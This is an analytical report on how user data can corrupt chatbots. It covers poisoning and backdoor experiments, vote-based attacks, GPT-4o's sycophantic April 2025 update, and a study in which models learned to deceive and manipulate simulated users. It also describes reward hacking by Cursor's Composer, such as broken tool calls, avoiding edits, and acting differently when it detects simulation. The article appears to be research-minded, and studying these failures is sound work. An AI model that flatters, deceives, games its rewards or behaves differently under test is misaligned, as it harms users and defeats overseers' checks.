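With 1% hostile conversations, DD-BART gave a toxic reply to nearly one toxic message in ten, but to only about one harmless message in 800. A developer who tested the new version with polite questions would probably think it was fine. *Optimus* cites the 1% figure from this study, but the figure fairly describes only the models' replies to toxic messages.

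A share of 30% is close to the share of BlenderBot 3's public conversations that Meta classed as adversarial. However, Meta counted much milder behavior as adversarial, while the attacker in this experiment was toxic at every opportunity.

The attacker's choice of remarks also mattered. At a 30% share, abusive tweets picked at random made DD-BART give toxic replies to only 1.5% of harmless messages, compared with 22% for toxic remarks that suited the conversation. The model was presumably learning which reply goes with which message, so pasting the same slurs everywhere may be an inefficient way to corrupt a chatbot. The choice of remarks made less difference to how the model answered toxic messages, and at a 1% share the random tweets did slightly more damage.

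Weeks and colleagues also tested backdoors. A chatbot with a backdoor behaves normally until a message contains a trigger, which is a word or phrase the attacker has chosen. When 10% of the conversations were hostile, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of harmless messages that contained the trigger and to 1.3% of those that didn't. Under the same attack, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 6% of harmless messages with the trigger, but this rose to 71% when the attacker used more repetitive insults. The drawback for the attacker is that a developer can look for repetition.

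Filtering the training data worked well against an attacker who did not try to evade it. When 30% of the conversations were hostile, filtering cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies from 22% to zero for harmless messages and from 61% to 6% for toxic ones. These figures overstate the filter's effect, because the researchers used the same classifier to filter the data and to judge the replies. Any toxic remark the classifier failed to recognise would have passed the filter and gone uncounted in the test.

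The researchers then let the attacker disguise the insults with synonyms, and retrained the classifier that judged the replies so that it could recognise the disguised insults. After filtering, DD-BART still gave toxic replies to 8% of harmless messages and 37% of toxic ones. A further filter on the chatbot's own replies lowered these rates to 1.7% and 18%.

The study has several limits besides its simulated users. Its original classifier caught only about two-thirds of toxic text, so the rates in the table are probably too low. BlenderBot resisted better than DD-BART. The researchers suspect its training on empathetic dialogue helped, but BlenderBot was also the larger model. The researchers didn't try to identify hostile accounts, as Meta's troll filters did. They also retrained each model only once, so the results don't show whether damage would build up over repeated updates or fade as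 ordinary conversations arrived.

### A larger model and a stronger defence

*Optimus*, by some of the same researchers, tested a larger model, Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which has 7 billion weights and had already had safety training. It also tested BlenderBot and a relative of DD-BART. This time the researchers trained the models on friendly small talk mixed with toxic exchanges from existing collections, instead of simulating conversations.

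The researchers ran the experiment with two kinds of toxicity. In one, 30% of 40,000 training examples contained overt abuse such as insults, threats and hate speech. In the other, 10% of 22,000 examples contained replies that are harmful only in context, such as agreeing with a hateful remark, stereotyping a group, or ignoring signs that someone might harm themselves. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-Chat replied harmfully to toxic messages. The researchers used their own classifier to find bad examples.

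| Training data for LLaMA-2-Chat | Overt abuse | Harmful in context |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic examples, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced with a polite stock line | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Replacement, then training to prefer the polite line | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The model's safety training didn't protect it. It did worse on overt abuse than either of the smaller models, which reached 14% and 23%. But the researchers trained it by a different method, so its size may not be the reason.

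Deleting flagged examples left a lot of toxicity, even though the classifier found more than 80% of the toxic examples in both collections. Replacing the bad replies worked much better, probably because the model then had examples of what to say to an abusive message. Meta had found with BlenderBot 3x that a single stock line makes a chatbot change the subject too often. The researchers report little loss of quality, but they measured it automatically and on harmless messages.

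None of the models became noticeably toxic towards people who sent harmless messages, even with 30% toxic examples, whereas DD-BART reached 22% in the earlier study. The results most likely differ because of the data. The toxic exchanges in *Optimus* came largely from Reddit and from people trying to bait chatbots, so a model could learn to be nasty only in conversations of that sort. In the earlier study, the attacker answered ordinary remarks with abuse, and the models learned to do the same. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of single exchanges.

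The researchers also repeated the earlier attack with disguised insults on DD-BART, and their defence cut the rate of toxic replies to toxic messages from 55% to 0.6%. The defence did less well in a stress test in which they made the classifier miss 85% of one type of harm. When that type was agreement with toxic remarks, the most common type in the collection, 46% of LLaMA-2-Chat's replies were still harmful, compared with about 60% without the defence. The abstract's claim that the method works even with extremely biased classifiers is therefore too strong.

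### What a frozen model does when provoked

A chatbot that nobody has corrupted can also give toxic replies to harmless-looking messages. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in frozen models. They sent messages from 4chan's /pol/ board and four Reddit communities to a small BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a chatbot trained on tweets, and scored every message and reply with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

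The figures imply that about 7% of the harmless /pol/ messages drew a toxic reply from BlenderBot, and about 4% from TwitterBot. For the Reddit messages, the rate was between 0.5% and 1.7%. Many of the /pol/ messages that drew toxic replies concerned race, gender or politics, and questions seemed to draw them more often than statements did. The classifier judged each message on its own, so it may have labeled some messages harmless that a person would not.

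The researchers then trained a program called ToxicBuddy on the messages that had worked, to write more of them. TwitterBot, one of the chatbots used to collect the training examples, gave toxic replies to 23% of ToxicBuddy's harmless messages. Against three other chatbots, ToxicBuddy's success rate was 3.3% to 8.3%, and improved versions of it reached up to 10.7%. A safety filter reduced the success rate to between 0.5% and 3.8%, but made the chatbots considerably less useful.

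These rates overlap with those of chatbots corrupted by training. After training on 30% hostile conversations, the BlenderBot in the retraining experiment gave toxic replies to 7.6% of harmless messages. ToxicBuddy got toxic replies 6.7% of the time from a large, frozen BlenderBot by choosing its messages well. The comparison is rough because the models and classifiers differed. Still, a developer would need an earlier checkpoint's replies to tell whether a chatbot had been corrupted or was only responding to well-chosen messages.

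Si and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and longer conversations probably give users more chances to provoke a toxic reply. *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2023) reports that an attack designed for longer conversations triggered toxic behaviour 67% of the time in its best case.

### Changing a shared model with votes

Hillel and colleagues inserted false claims into a model with 7 billion parameters by voting for some of its replies and against others. In their main experiments, the attacker cast 200 of the 2,000 votes, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary ratings. They then asked the retrained model to choose between a true statement and a false one.

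Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the attack mostly removed the model's preference for the true statement and created at most a weak preference for the false one. The attack worked better with false financial news, which the model chose 34% of the time before and 81% afterwards. With only 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the figure was still 73%.

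Hostile votes had much less effect when the model answered in its own words, as a chatbot normally does. With up to 5,000 votes, as many as 40% of them hostile, it gave its usual answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them hostile, it repeated the false claim 16% of the time. The exception was programming, where, after 200 hostile votes, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

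With another common training method, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open answers, although they call this comparable. They tried only a handful of claims and couldn't test any safeguards commercial developers may have. For example, if a developer limited how many votes each account contributes, one person would have to open many accounts to have the same effect.

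### 250 documents

The strongest evidence that a fixed number of bad examples can be enough to corrupt a model comes from work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

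The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1, a safety-trained model with 8 billion weights, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a developer who keeps training may unknowingly undo some of the damage.

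This result differs greatly from what people believe happened to Tay. A backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the trigger, whereas Tay's critics described a chatbot that had become racist in general. Also, most of the poisoned text was in the material a model first learns language from, which users can't add to just by chatting. The largest model had less than a tenth as many weights as BlenderBot 3, so it isn't yet known whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models.

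### Why a count and a percentage lead to different conclusions

Suppose two chatbots each train on a day's conversations, 10,000 for one and 10 million for the other. If an attack needs 1% of the data, the attackers must supply 100 conversations to corrupt the small chatbot and 100,000 to corrupt the large one, so a large user base is good protection. If the attack needs 250 conversations whatever the size of the data, the large chatbot is just as easy to corrupt. The attack is also harder to find in the large chatbot's data, because only one conversation in 40,000 is hostile.

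Which rule applies probably depends on whether the ordinary data contradict the attack. Hardly any clean document contains a secret trigger, and no ordinary user has an opinion about an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why extra ordinary votes did so little to cancel the hostile ones. But every polite answer to an everyday question is a counterexample to general rudeness, so a large number of polite conversations should help protect a chatbot from becoming rude to everyone.

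The toxicity experiments don't test this explanation. Weeks and colleagues always trained on 24,000 conversations, so the number of hostile conversations and their share rose together. A 10% share always meant 2,400 hostile conversations. An experiment that held those 2,400 fixed and added ten times as many ordinary conversations would show whether the share or the number matters.

A large service can defend against attacks that need a fixed number of hostile conversations by training on a random sample of its conversations. If it samples 1%, attackers must supply about 25,000 hostile conversations to get 250 into the training data. Sampling doesn't help against attacks that need a fixed percentage, because it removes hostile and ordinary conversations in the same proportion.

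### How long the attackers would need

Suppose a chatbot has 6,000 conversations a day and its developer retrains it every four days, after 24,000 conversations, the number that Weeks and colleagues collected for each model. Twenty people who each held 30 hostile conversations a day would supply 2,400 of the 24,000, or 10%. In the retraining experiment, that share was enough to make DD-BART give toxic answers to 3.4% of harmless messages and 38% of toxic ones.

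If the chatbot has 60,000 conversations a day, the same twenty people supply only 1% of them and would need about 180 more people to reach 10%. Continuing for more days won't raise their share, because ordinary users add to the data just as steadily. Persistence does help an attack that depends on the number of hostile inputs rather than their share. One person casting 30 hostile votes a day would take just over three days to cast the 100 that Hillel and colleagues mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

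The same arithmetic can be roughly applied to Tay. If each of its roughly 96,000 tweets answered a message from a user, trolls would have needed to send 9,600 messages to make 10% of the total hostile. In the ten hours or so between the 4chan thread and the shutdown, 200 trolls could have done this by sending 48 messages each, or about five an hour, which seems well within their ability. But for those messages to corrupt Tay as in these experiments, Microsoft would have had to train a new version on them and release it before midnight, and there is no evidence that it did.

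All these times are estimates of how long it would take to supply the input. Nobody has observed a chatbot becoming corrupted at these speeds. In the retraining experiment, programs wrote all the conversations, and the researchers set the hostile share themselves. The estimates assume steady traffic, no filtering, a developer who trains on everything, and a chatbot that responds as DD-BART did. The BlenderBot in the same study was less affected. The estimates also leave out the time needed to train, test and release the new version. Real attackers might get bored or banned before the four days ended, or they might attract press coverage and many more recruits.

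## GPT-4o in April 2025: a bad update that passed its checks

Users can make a chatbot worse without attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and had tested it in several ways before release.

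### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

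Most of the mockery was about the flattery, but OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. By late Tuesday every user had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation that day, 29 April, and a longer one on 2 May.

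The system prompt may have been part of the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it before and after the fix. His copy of the earlier version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI still replaced the model after editing the prompt, so it presumably didn't think the prompt was the whole cause.

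### What the release gate found

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company narrowed these to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The version it released was known internally as HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
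| Expert spot checks | Conversations with staff who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Trial with a small number of users | Votes, choices between two replies, and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
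| Sycophancy test | Not part of the gate | None |

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. A flattering chatbot can harm users who have no bad intentions, so the safety tests largely did not cover this fault.

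The published accounts of the spot checks differ. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem there but never recorded it as a formal finding, though OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely than its employees did.

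The order of the checks may also have mattered. OpenAI lists the spot checks before the user trial, but the Times reports that the team reviewed HH after it. If the Times is right, the company already had figures in favour of HH when the team objected to it.

Those figures were not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and then counted the same kind of votes in the trial. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on that measure. Meta had a similar problem with BlenderBot 3x, because it used the same reward model to grade both the training replies and the results.

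The trial may have measured users' preferences correctly. The people who complained after the release were OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have kept enjoying the compliments. But people can like a reply that is dishonest or bad for them, and the trial did not test for either problem.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

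OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the subjective impressions of some expert testers. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

### How votes entered the training

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal replies, then trains it further with several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine which reply is rewarded more.

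The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought this had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

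Hill and Valentino-DeVries are less cautious and write that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's more careful wording is safer to rely on, because the company hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, such as training the same update without the votes.

A made-up example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. One change raises approval's share to 30%, and the candid reply still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. A second change would have the same effect if made alone. With both changes, approval counts for 40%, and training favours the flattering reply,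 by 0.66 to 0.64.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies as well as on their votes. ChatGPT asked for these choices millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on such data showed little improvement on tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. The approach also greatly increased ChatGPT's daily use. Engineers kept using it for later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

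### Why sincere votes can mislead

People usually rate a reply when they read it. Someone told that their risky business plan is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs up, then lose money on the plan six months later, when nobody will ask them to change the rating. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem when it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users may also prefer a reply that supports what they already believe, or fail to notice that it is wrong. They can do all this without malice, unlike the attacker in the experiments who voted for false claims on purpose. Meta's troll filters would probably not have helped either, because they removed users whose feedback differed from predictions. If most people enjoy compliments, such a filter may remove the few who object.

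If the votes did help make GPT-4o sycophantic, users corrupted it in the same sense as those who taught SimSimi insults, because one group of users changed the replies that others received. But the people who gave a thumbs up to a kind reply could hardly have known that they were helping to teach ChatGPT to flatter other users.

### Models trained to please simulated users

About five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model mainly to win users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion weights, and used other language models to play the users.

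The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, in which users sought support for problems such as addiction, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in all. A simulated user rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with the new model until ratings stopped rising.

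Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of booking. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

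The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, so that the rest gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their profiles and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Those profiles contained a strong hint, because they described the users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But when half the users were susceptible, the model could also learn to identify them from an arbitrary clue, such as whether their favourite colour was red or blue.

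In another version of the half-and-half experiment, both groups of users started with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only as the conversation went on. It learned to identify users who would reward bad advice, but made frequent errors. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but they improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but with the booking assistant it mostly replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage users, such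 as asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no clear change after the training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference from the original model. A developer could therefore add a sycophancy test to its release checks and still miss a model that manipulates a small group of users. GPT-4o's flattery was easier to catch because so many people could see it.

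The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers prompted to reward bad behaviour. They admit that some of the situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The 2% was also a setting they chose, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. They rewarded the model almost entirely for approval, whereas OpenAI combined votes with other signals. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a commercial product.

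### The promised changes

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good, a rule that would have stopped the April update. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

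The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March with improvements in maths, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was available for only about five days, so it can't explain a problem that continued through the spring and summer. OpenAI and some experts say it is still unclear to what extent chatbots cause such crises.

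### Whether the changes lasted

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users found the new model cold, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. OpenAI told the Journal that it balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

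The incentive that had contributed to the April failure was therefore still there. The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release that December. Those employees may not have been worried about sycophancy, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI doesn't seem to have described keeping the promise by blocking an update over its personality. Such a case would be better evidence that the new rule works.

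GPT-4o remained available until 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because use had declined. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Journal report that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

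The newer models appear to be better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Journal report from October 2026, repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also cites a team from City University of New York and King's College London, which found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These outside findings are stronger evidence than the company's own figure, though they concern vulnerable users more than everyday flattery.

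The recent evidence on everyday flattery is thinner. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then expressed the opposite opinion in a new conversation. ChatGPT partly agreed with the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second, qualifying both answers. One pair of answers can't establish a tendency, and the second opinion may have been easier to defend.

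## Cursor's coding models: updates from user behaviour every few hours

The code-editor company Cursor has updated its models within hours, while OpenAI took months with GPT-4o. Cursor uses what programmers do with a model's output as feedback, instead of asking them to vote. It started with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and later added Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks.

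### Tab

Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough in a prediction, the editor shows it, and the user can press the Tab key to accept it. Wrong suggestions distract users, so the model has to determine when to show nothing.

A developer can use a separate filter to hide suggestions that users will probably reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the suggestion model itself to withhold them. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only if p is above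 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

The model's choices vary at random. For each choice, the training software calculates which change to the weights would have made that choice more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. It averages the results over many requests and uses the average to adjust the weights, so that well-rewarded choices become more common.

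The average is correct only if the model being trained made the choices. If users accept a kind of suggestion 15% of the time, it scores −0.10 on average, so training makes it rarer. The next checkpoint might show it only where it fits better, raising acceptance to 35% and the average score to +0.10. Training on the old data would still suppress the suggestion, even though it had become worth showing. Cursor has to put each checkpoint in front of users to get fresh data, which is why it works in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The company calls this online reinforcement learning, though it is really continual learning in quick batches.

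The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Most of the benefit was therefore fewer interruptions, which was the aim of the reward.

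Fast updates may not have been necessary for this. GitHub reports a similar change in a comparable feature of its coding assistant, Copilot, through a much slower process. Its November 2025 model showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the May model, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. GitHub had trained on editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company and on scores from another AI model. Over the summer, it tested and rejected nearly thirty candidates before one succeeded in a trial with users. The two products started from different baselines, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

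### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding model, reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. It is trained mostly in simulated coding sessions, which reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but are less accurate about how the programmer behaves. In March 2026 Cursor said it had added training on real sessions, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning (RL).

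Each five-hour cycle starts with billions of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor trains on rewards taken from these sessions and tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions before deploying it. Because the cycle is short, each round can use data from the same model it is training. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy even with such recent data, so each update needs a large batch, and that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

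One of the tests, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the agent receives a short complaint that a job has failed even though later attempts at the job succeeded. The agent has to trace the fault through server logs to a bug in a build tool. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The company has separate tests for ambiguous requests, questions the agent should answer without editing anything, and interruptions by the user.

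Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a trial with users and reported three results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The company measured these figures itself, and it doesn't give the number of users, the length of the trial or the margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%, which is a small gain but a useful one if it can be repeated.

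Programmers may also keep code that isn't good. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that people sometimes accept a suggestion because correcting it would be more work. Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, says in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* that users of coding agents tend to accept everything and discover five commits (saved sets of changes) later that something has broken. He recommends learning from edits, undos and retries, which is close to Cursor's first two measures.

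A five-hour cycle can use only the corrections that arrive in time. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A bug that appears the next day came from a checkpoint that Cursor has already replaced several times, so using fresh data conflicts with waiting to see whether the code works. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result.

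### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor has reported two faults in Composer's rewards that led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Say a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the chance of success on a hard task is 20%. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no penalty. Each penalty made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and so made broken calls more likely. This is enough to explain the broken calls, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as bad examples, but doesn't say how it found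 the problem.

The second fault was harder to recognise, because good programmers also ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. However many questions it asked, the reward never made another one worse than editing. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but didn't publish the new formula.

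This fault could also make the trial's main result look better than it was. If Composer avoids the edits that users are most likely to undo, a larger share of the remaining edits will stay in the code. Cursor doesn't say when the fault occurred or whether it affected the trial. Reporting the number of edits alongside the share that users kept would have shown whether it did.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live training because real users notice when they don't get what they need. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Both faults arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but that couldn't affect the training while Cursor was discarding those examples.

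### What an automatic gate can miss

Cursor caught the decline in editing through monitoring, and it doesn't say that any of its pre-release tests had failed. Some of the affected checkpoints probably reached users, since the rewards came from sessions with deployed versions. The tests may have mainly measured whether Composer could solve a problem, and so missed that it was trying less often.

A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the last one can also miss a gradual decline. One release every five hours is about 34 a week. If each release made Composer 1% less likely to edit, every comparison might look like random variation, but after a week Composer would edit 29% less often. Comparing every new checkpoint with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal the trend. It isn't public whether Cursor does this.

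Composer may also behave differently in tests than with users. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that have earned rewards in simulations. He was describing training, but Cursor runs CursorBench on the same infrastructure. A checkpoint could therefore behave well on the benchmark and badly with users, or the reverse.

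Faults also appeared in simulated training. While developing Composer 2, Cursor saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Composer 2.5 brought more reward hacking, which the company traced with automated monitoring tools, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). People still have to decide what to monitor, and new kinds of reward hacking may not show up in existing measurements.

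Shopify, whose software runs online shops, says its engineers check their measurements by deliberately making one behaviour of a system worse and seeing whether the corresponding score falls. Cursor could do the same with a version of Composer that asks needless questions. If that version passed the gate, the company would know it needed another test.

Rapid releases also mean that more work is lost when a fault is discovered late. If a fault goes unnoticed for a week, Cursor can restore the checkpoint from before it began, but it loses any improvements from the roughly 34 updates since then. It also can't safely reuse that week's data, because the data came from faulty models. One Hacker News commenter made a related complaint, saying that programmers would be debugging "against a moving target" if the model under their tools changed every few hours.

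### What a hostile user could do

Cursor's users have less to gain from an attack than Tay's did, because Composer's work appears in one programmer's editor, while Tay posted its replies where thousands of people could see them. Most coding requests also have little to do with subjects like Hitler or feminism, so a troll would struggle to produce a screenshot worth sharing.

The route into the model is also narrower, because Composer's live training rewards or penalises its own output, not text that users write. An attacker could ask Composer to install a malicious package and then keep the edit, but this would mainly teach the model to install that package on request. To harm other people, the attacker needs Composer to choose the package when nobody has mentioned it.

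An attacker could make a vague request many times, keep the edits that happened to use the package and complain about the rest. The voting attack by Hillel and colleagues also relied on random variation to produce the desired output. It worked with insecure code, so a model isn't safe from manipulation just because it only writes programs. A Hacker News reader asked whether a small share of Composer's users could promote a poisoned package for some niche task.

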